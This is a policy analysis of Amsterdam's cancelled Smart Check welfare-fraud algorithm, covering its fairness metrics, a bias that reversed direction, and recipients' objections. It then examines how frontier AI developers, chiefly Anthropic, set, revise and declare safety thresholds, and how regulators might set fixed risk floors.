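When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may stop during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which draws on joint reporting by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

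In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it did. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, because recipients must repay any benefits they weren't entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

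Officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits, and resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Amsterdam's team chose a type of model in which people can see how each input affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an employee would check each flag before any investigation and staff would make the final decision.

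### What the recipients' council wanted

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on work and welfare. Smart Check's developers presented the model to the council in autumn 2021 and answered questions. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings. In a letter of March 2022, they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

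The city's own project record, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), calls the council's contribution valuable and summarises three objections from its members. They thought it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. They also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

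Some arithmetic supports the second objection. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of the benefit population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If both figures apply to the same 100 people, at least four of the seven flagged have committed no fraud. Some of those four may have made honest mistakes worth correcting, but the council could reasonably ask whether that justified the intrusion.

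The developers acted on the first objection by removing age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and by reducing the number of inputs. They also took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. They did little about democratic control before the pilot. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work, and council member Elisabeth IJmker complained that councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

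The recipients therefore changed the model's design but not the decision to use it. Even the design change was limited, because other inputs can act as proxies for age. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have supported any version of Smart Check. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, so the group representing the people under scrutiny was outnumbered.

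### The city's choice of metric

The city chose the fairness metric. Neither its project record nor Lighthouse Reports' account describes the recipients taking any part in that choice.

The metric was the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model flags wrongly. Let D = 1 mean that the model flags an application, and Y = 0 that the application is sound and needs no investigation. The model is fair on this metric if

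P(D = 1, Y = 0 | G = A) = P(D = 1, Y = 0 | G = B)

The city's reasoning was that a needless investigation harms people, so every group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged applications that turn out to be sound, because it thought that metric was more about the model's efficiency than its impact on vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated both, along with two other metrics, for the first version of the model:

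| Metric | What it measures | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applications flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | Share of all applications wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of sound applications flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applications that were sound | 33.3% | 39.6% |

On the first three metrics the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and on the fourth it was harder on Dutch ones.

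The city's metric, the false positive share, can show an equal burden on two groups even when honest applicants in one are more likely to be wrongly flagged, a weakness that the city's rationale obscures. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of applications that are sound. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applications in this data were sound, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones. If the city had equalised the false positive share at 15%, the model would still have flagged 37% of sound non-Dutch applications (15/40.3) and 28% of sound Dutch ones (15/53.0). The two metrics would give closer results among ordinary applicants, few of whom need investigating.

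Somebody also had to choose which groups to compare and which gaps to correct. The city adjusted the model only for nationality. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, had helped found Women on Welfare in the late 1970s, and she might well have wanted the same effort for women and single parents. Lighthouse Reports found that parents were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality widened the gap for full-time parents. A spokesperson later said the city's bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children.

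### A bias that changed direction

The city first tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the opposite for cases that didn't deserve investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between problem applications and characteristics common among migrants. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they introduce a model.

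| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no gap | Men still at a disadvantage |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

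The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored almost 1,600 applications, and investigators could now act on its flags. The model's biases reversed and now ran in the same direction as the caseworkers'.

Accounts of how well the model worked conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely more likely to identify applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because it published its method and data, though it depended on city staff to run its tests on the confidential records. Lighthouse Reports also points out that the model replaced the caseworkers' first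 check during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

The model probably flagged too many people because the city had set the threshold too low. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain than the excess flags.

The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability would be about 3%. A pilot of this size could therefore show a worrying difference and still leave officials unsure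 whether it was real.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council endorsed his decision the following April. Of the three possible explanations, the recipients' objections are the weakest. The city had received their letter before it tested the first model, and still spent another year preparing the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the councillors who ended the project had concerns that "reflected those of" the Participation Council, but the alderman had already stopped it. After the childcare scandal, officials would also already have known that bias was a danger.

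The city's own tests explain more of the outcome. The team knew from the start that it would have to cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias. The alderman's stated reason for cancelling was that the city couldn't be certain of meeting its condition on preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning likewise said that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The condition required the city to show that the model didn't discriminate, so an inconclusive result counted as a failure.

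Someone still had to decide whether the test result justified another year of work or abandoning the project. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The published accounts mention no figure for how large a gap between groups would end the project, and no pilot can prove that a model has no bias.

Politics probably influenced that choice. Early in November, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended that it stop the pilot. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Groot Wassink later told councillors that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says officials ended the project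 "as political pressure mounted". But in a letter of 10 October, the City of Amsterdam (2023) had rejected giving up algorithms altogether, citing benefits such as automated parking checks.

Most likely, the poor results made the project hard to defend, and the political risk made the alderman unwilling to give it another year. If the results had been good, the city would probably have continued despite the recipients' objections, as it had after their letter.

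### What the case can show

In Amsterdam, welfare recipients gave advice and the city set the criteria, so the pilot didn't test negotiated criteria. It shows that advice can change a system's inputs without changing its purpose or its measure of success. It also shows that a public body will sometimes act on its own failed test, after spending roughly €500,000 on development and €35,000 on Deloitte's contract. The case doesn't refute Pandey and Saxena's theory of the legibility trap, since the recipients had no power to hold the city to account.

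Van der Vliet said that the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" her group had opposed the pilot. The council deserves some credit for foreseeing the general danger, but it did not foresee the particular fault. Its recorded complaint about bias concerned variables such as age, while the model that failed was biased against women and Dutch nationals.

There are few similar cases. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system based on five years of decisions, notes how little evidence exists on how deployed public-sector AI behaves. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects but includes only those with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so it can't show how often organisations consult people and ignore them. Amsterdam is also probably unusually open, because it handed over its code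 and documents immediately, whereas Lighthouse Reports had needed more than a year to get similar material elsewhere.

### Making a complaint into a repeatable test

The recipients' criteria would have bound the city only if someone had turned them into tests and a failed test had stopped the model whether or not the alderman agreed. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), the Montreal researcher Rashid Mushkani proposes organising this through a Participation Ledger, a shared digital record that links what participants contribute to what developers change.

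Mushkani illustrates the ledger with an image generator used in public consultations on urban design. Residents notice that its pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator records the complaint, along with the residents' terms for consent, privacy and payment. The developers change the generator's instructions, link the change to the complaint, and attach a test with a fixed set of prompts and the residents' own scoring guide. Version 1 passes the test, but the updated version 2 fails it, and the ledger records that the fault has returned.

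A steward, usually a community organisation, can then issue a "capability voucher" that pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault and the system passes again. The residents also earn a "participation credit" because their test caught the problem. The organisation that adopts the ledger decides what payment credits bring, and the credits aren't a currency themselves. Mushkani suggests caps and quality checks in case people submit poor tests to collect credits.

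In Amsterdam, the ledger could have linked the objection to age with the removal of that input. A useful test would also compare wrongful flags among younger and older applicants each time the city changed the model. But rerunning a test only on new versions isn't enough, because in the pilot the same reweighted model passed the city's nationality check on old applications and failed it on new ones. The model could have kept passing a test with fixed inputs. Mushkani's design also allows for scheduled audits, which for a welfare model would need to use new applications.

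A voucher in the ledger works only if the organisation has built it into its software controls or accepted it in a contract. It also needs a lasting steward, and the Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024. A city that wanted to bind itself could write the vouchers into an ordinance and give them to a body that it couldn't easily abolish. It would also need an independent auditor to run the tests, since developers who tested their own systems could avoid triggering a voucher.

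Each entry in the record carries a digital fingerprint, so an auditor can detect whether someone later altered or deleted it. This doesn't help if the developers never record a complaint, which Mushkani considers a primary risk. He suggests letting stewards co-sign changes, or blocking a release that lacks a linked test. Even then, somebody outside the development team would have to notice that a complaint was missing.

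### Gaps in four projects

Mushkani checked the public documents of four participatory urban AI projects for the information a ledger would need. The projects included the image generator for consultations and a system that rates how inclusive streets are.

| Information | Projects that gave details | Projects that gave partial details | Projects that gave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they recruited participants | 3 | 1 | 0 |
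| Who did what, including intermediaries | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Consent and privacy terms | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Payment terms | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Links between contributions and changes | 0 | 3 | 1 |

None of the projects let an outsider trace a particular comment to a particular change. One reported more than 42,000 image annotations without specifying payment terms for the annotators. Mushkani co-wrote papers on at least three of the projects, so the gaps arose even among researchers committed to participation. He relied on published documents, however, and a project might have paid people or recorded their influence without publishing the details.

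The ledger is still a proposal. Mushkani has checked that software can store and validate sample entries in the required format, but he hasn't reported using the ledger in a working public service. He stresses that it isn't a legal instrument and that organisations might fill in the fields without giving up any power.

### Demands that no test can satisfy

The Participation Council's main demand was that the city end the experiment. The city refused, so there would be no change to link to that demand in the ledger. The ledger could still link the council's complaint about age to a change and to a test that the model passed. An auditor who counted completed links could therefore conclude that participation had worked well, despite the city's refusal.

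Vouchers only partly solve this. In Mushkani's example, a voucher pauses a system until developers repair it, which assumes that a repair would satisfy the objectors. De Zwart thought Smart Check's faults were "unfixable" because the city was using data on past behaviour to judge what people would do, and reducing the error rate would not resolve that objection. A city could use vouchers more broadly and require an elected body to approve a system before anyone activates it, much as Oakland's ordinance does for surveillance technology. It could then publish the recipients' refusal next to the vote, and test only approved systems.

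But harm can continue after a city abandons a system. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city was choosing a biased process by returning to the old one. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always maintained this. According to a letter from the City of Amsterdam, councillors have asked how officials prevent bias when handling benefit applications. The city also promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

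Tests could help here if participants applied them to the decision to investigate someone, whether a caseworker or the model makes it. The recipients could have required that no group's false positive share exceed another's by more than a tenth, measured every year on a random sample of applications. That rule would have covered the caseworkers before the pilot, the model during it, and the caseworkers again after the city switched the model off.

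## Who sets AI safety thresholds, and how fixed they are

Amsterdam required its officials to show that Smart Check didn't discriminate, but apparently never said how large a gap between groups would end the project, so the alderman had to decide. The companies that build the most capable AI systems face the same problem with much worse harms, such as biological attacks. They publish safety thresholds, which are limits on risk or dangerous capability set before testing. If a system exceeds one, its developer must hold it back or add safeguards. Developers write most of these thresholds, decide when a system has crossed them, and can rewrite them, so the thresholds are less fixed than people who want to keep them out of any negotiation usually assume.

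### Risk and capability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish limits on risk from limits on capability. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

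The simplest measure of risk multiplies the two parts:

risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

An AI system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people has the same expected deaths, 100 a year, as a system certain to kill 100 people every year. Many people would consider the first system worse, because a society can recover from 100 deaths far more easily than from a million. Rather than set a single limit on expected deaths, regulators more often set several limits, each pairing a number of deaths with a probability, so they can treat the two cases differently.

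A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through the production of a biological weapon. The same capability can carry very different risks depending on how many people try to misuse it. Suppose ten groups a year try to make such a weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.02 a year, which is one extra success per century on average. If 100 groups try each year, the same model causes one extra success per decade.

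Developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk because they can test a model, but can only guess how many people will misuse it and how well society will defend itself. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would raise risk above that level, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. In 2024 they found that companies seemed to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely the harm was. A company that leaves out likelihood can't tell whether its threshold allows one extra attack per century or one per decade.

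The EU's AI Act relies on a still rougher measure, the amount of computation used in training. It classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if developers used more than 10^25 computing operations to train them. Koessler and colleagues think computing power is useful for identifying models that need closer scrutiny, but too indirect a measure of risk to decide whether a company may release one.

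### How developers define a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. It has thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on, and automated research. The first threshold applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

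Although Anthropic calls this a threshold, it is closer to the hypothetical lender's principle of equal treatment than to the four-fifths rule. It identifies what to avoid but doesn't specify how much help is "significant" or how to measure it. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a system has crossed a threshold. Until October 2024, it named evaluations in advance. It then switched to requiring a general case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It explained that preset tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These reasons are sensible, but a company that chooses its tests as it goes has more room to get the result it wants.

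The verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could help a novice make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, although it thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much.

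Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The decision needs approval from both bodies only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the trust. Outside reviewers can criticise an assessment in public but can't overrule it.

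OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely on capability thresholds and decide internally when a model has reached them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition specifies a severity but no probability, and a risk threshold needs both. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company's own governance councils decide how to respond.

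### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Companies can weaken a threshold without changing its wording by changing what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were well below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

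In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment. It now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

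Anthropic's public explanations were more commercial. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Some commitments remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match their protections and to delay until it can make the argument too. Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and careless, which is the situation that worries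 Anthropic most.

Critics objected to how the promise had been presented as well as to its removal. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic on the forum LessWrong had expected Anthropic to revise the policy as it learned more, but had not understood that the whole commitment depended on other companies making similar ones. If so, the critic argued, Anthropic could have said this at the start. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe the company broke its word, and that some no longer trust AI companies' safety commitments at all. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes the company's honesty about what it can promise but worries that other developers will weaken their own policies.

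Even if Anthropic is right that a lone pause would do little good, its critics may be right that it misled people. The argument about competitors was available in 2023, and other developers had made it openly. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

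Anthropic still paused releases after dropping the promise. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Because the pause is voluntary, the company can also choose to end it.

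### One threshold, rewritten four times

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much a limit can change as models approach it. The company worries that using AI to speed up AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it in two: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
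| February 2026 | Described the speed-up as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Specified that AI capabilities, rather than researchers' productivity, must improve at double the rate |
| July 2026 | Ruled out cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |
| November 2026 | Declared the threshold met |

Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed the old threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also crosses it if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause.

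"Double" has a particular meaning here. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which together make a 9-fold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81. More generally, if normal progress multiplies the total by *g* each year and progress speeds up by a factor *a*, the new yearly improvement is

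g^a

With *g* = 9, a factor of 2 gives 81 and a factor of 1.97 gives about 76.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration by a factor of less than 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

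Anthropic's latest policy revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that METR assessed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens by listing changes to the policy, including new definitions of two of the thresholds that the rest of the report applies. Anthropic probably did not make these changes to avoid meeting a threshold, although a company close to a limit has an obvious motive to move it. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the revised threshold, "based on what we expect from future models", and a company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to declare it met on the basis of a forecast.

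The declaration still gave outsiders little to check. Anthropic made it in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. The company didn't specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but because of the redactions, the public has to trust either Anthropic or METR.

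The declaration did not trigger a pause either. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour more systematically. It must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a model that crosses the threshold. But a day before the declaration, the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed the threshold. In November it was still "evaluating the implications".

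### What governments require

Governments have mostly asked companies to set their own thresholds for how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable. According to GovAI, the frameworks these companies wrote then served as a foundation for laws that now bind them in California, New York and the EU.

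The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted, goes furthest. Under the safety chapter published in July 2025, a company that signs must describe risk tiers for each systemic risk, such as attacks with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must also allow a safety margin, and may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

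The code is stricter than a voluntary policy because companies have to justify their tiers to the EU's AI Office. But it contains no figure like the nuclear industry's 1 in 10,000, so two companies could sign it, set different limits for the same danger and both comply.

The US government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the companies agreed to guard against AI gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety. *Trump's AI "constitution"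 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the companies' terms as "police yourselves".

Controls and audits of this kind can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but they don't set the acceptable level of risk. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but now proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If such a limit became law, a company's board could not vote to change it. The law would also address Anthropic's complaint about competitors better than the company's own policy does, at least among companies in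 the same country.

### What the public would accept

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds and call for a discussion of how much risk society is willing to accept. The US nuclear power regulator set a precedent in the early 1980s when it consulted the public on its safety goals.

AI companies have asked the public easier questions than how much catastrophic risk it would tolerate. Anthropic's survey of Americans didn't establish how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they wanted a company to hold a model back, and OpenAI's exercise was about a chatbot's answers. The citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry came closer, because jurors had to weigh accuracy against explanation, but they considered only ordinary decisions such as shortlisting job applicants.

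Even a direct question would be hard to word. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. Many people might agree to that for a useful product. But if developers released 100 such models, and each independently added a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be

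1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100

or about 1%. Someone could accept each release and reject the total. A survey would have to show people both figures, and a jury would have time to discuss which of them a threshold should limit.

People would also need to know what they were getting in return. Most of those at risk did not choose to build the system and may never use it, so a question about benefits "to society" could hide that the benefits and risks fall on different people.

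### Do value judgments make thresholds negotiable?

Safety thresholds contain value judgments. Koessler and colleagues identify three that setting a risk threshold requires: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Thresholds can also depend on who is at risk. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Capability thresholds involve the same kinds of choice, but less visibly. No experiment could show that Anthropic should set its threshold where progress doubles rather than where it rises by half.

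If stakeholders negotiate anything, it should be where to set a safety threshold and what happens when a model crosses it. Whether a model has crossed it is a different kind of question. METR and Anthropic disagreed over the evidence for this, and better evidence could have settled much of their disagreement.

Even where a safety threshold is a value judgment, stakeholders don't necessarily have to negotiate it. Speed limits and the legal limit on alcohol for drivers are value judgments too, and legislators set them without bargaining with each driver. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, draws two tests of legitimate authority from political theory. People should receive reasons they could reasonably accept for a decision, and those it affects should have a practical way to challenge, review and override it. A regulator that published its reasons and had to answer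 appeals could pass both tests without negotiating a threshold. A negotiation could fail both if participants met in private and nobody else could challenge the result.

Catastrophic risks also make consent impractical. Some industries treat a risk as acceptable if the people exposed to it agree, but a pandemic could reach everyone. Participants who accepted jobs or money in return for a looser limit would also be accepting the risk for people who had not agreed to it. Thresholds still involve value judgments, which is a reason for the public to help set them through consultations, juries and elections.

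The usual defence of fixed thresholds is that no interested party should be able to lower them. This applies even more strongly to the company whose product is being tested, so anyone who objects to stakeholders negotiating thresholds should also object to the way companies change them now. When a developer makes its safeguards depend on what its rivals do, the rivals' choices help set the limit, and the people at risk have no say.

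Thresholds sometimes need to change. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026 to match the danger more closely, and keeping a poorly targeted threshold just for consistency would not make anyone safer. But a company can loosen a threshold as easily as it can correct one. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. A regulator could let developers tighten a threshold immediately but require notice, published reasons and outside approval before they loosen one.

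## Combining a fixed safety floor with negotiated criteria

The compromise position is to set a safety floor, made up of thresholds that no negotiation may lower, and let stakeholders negotiate everything else about a system. If developers needed outside approval to loosen those thresholds, the negotiations would not put them at risk.

As a rule, an operator may deploy a system only if

s_i ≤ L_i for every safety metric i, and c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m ≥ k

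Here s_i is the system's result on a safety metric and L_i is the limit for that metric. Stakeholders have negotiated m criteria, and c_j is 1 if the system meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. To pass, the system must stay within every safety limit and meet at least k of the m negotiated criteria. If k is smaller than m, it can fail some negotiated criteria and still pass, but even meeting all of them doesn't make up for breaking a safety limit.

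The choice of k, the number of criteria a system must meet, matters a good deal. Suppose stakeholders agree on five criteria and a system has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. It has a 59% chance of meeting all five and a 92% chance of meeting at least four. But if four are enough, the operator can choose which one to fail, and will probably pick the most expensive. The system could then pass its audit while failing the only criterion a small group cared about. Stakeholders could prevent this by making some criteria compulsory. In the credit study by Luo and colleagues, the stakeholders who combined metrics went further and required the model to pass every one.

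### Who holds this view

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes an early version of this approach for chatbots that adapt to their users. The company providing the model blocks illegal material such as terrorist content, the company building an application may add restrictions, and users choose the rest. Users cannot override either company's restrictions, and the application company cannot override the model provider's. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) likewise proposes letting users choose a chatbot's tone and format while keeping factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone.

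In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend a "non-negotiable floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They treat competence as the goal and the other three as constraints, so a model may not lie even if lying would help the user. Above the floor, they want models to adapt to real differences in values, such as how much weight people give to economic growth or conservation.

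These proposals are mainly about how a model should behave towards its users. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the audit rule. It recommends that governments and developers set thresholds for intolerable risks through "multi-stakeholder deliberations", with a safety margin because risk estimates are uncertain.

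### The British regulator's three bands

Safety regulators outside AI have combined fixed limits with trade-offs for decades. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Until then, people had tended to regard industrial risk as a matter for experts. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), in which it described final judgements about tolerable risk as "not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risk.

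HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extended the approach to other industries. It divides risks into three bands:

| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator reduces the risk or stops, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
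| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | The operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually no further action |

Regulators still use the bands. In 2025 HSE was republishing the framework online and did not intend to change its principles. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making (RIRDM)*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, places tolerability of risk "at the heart of our framework".

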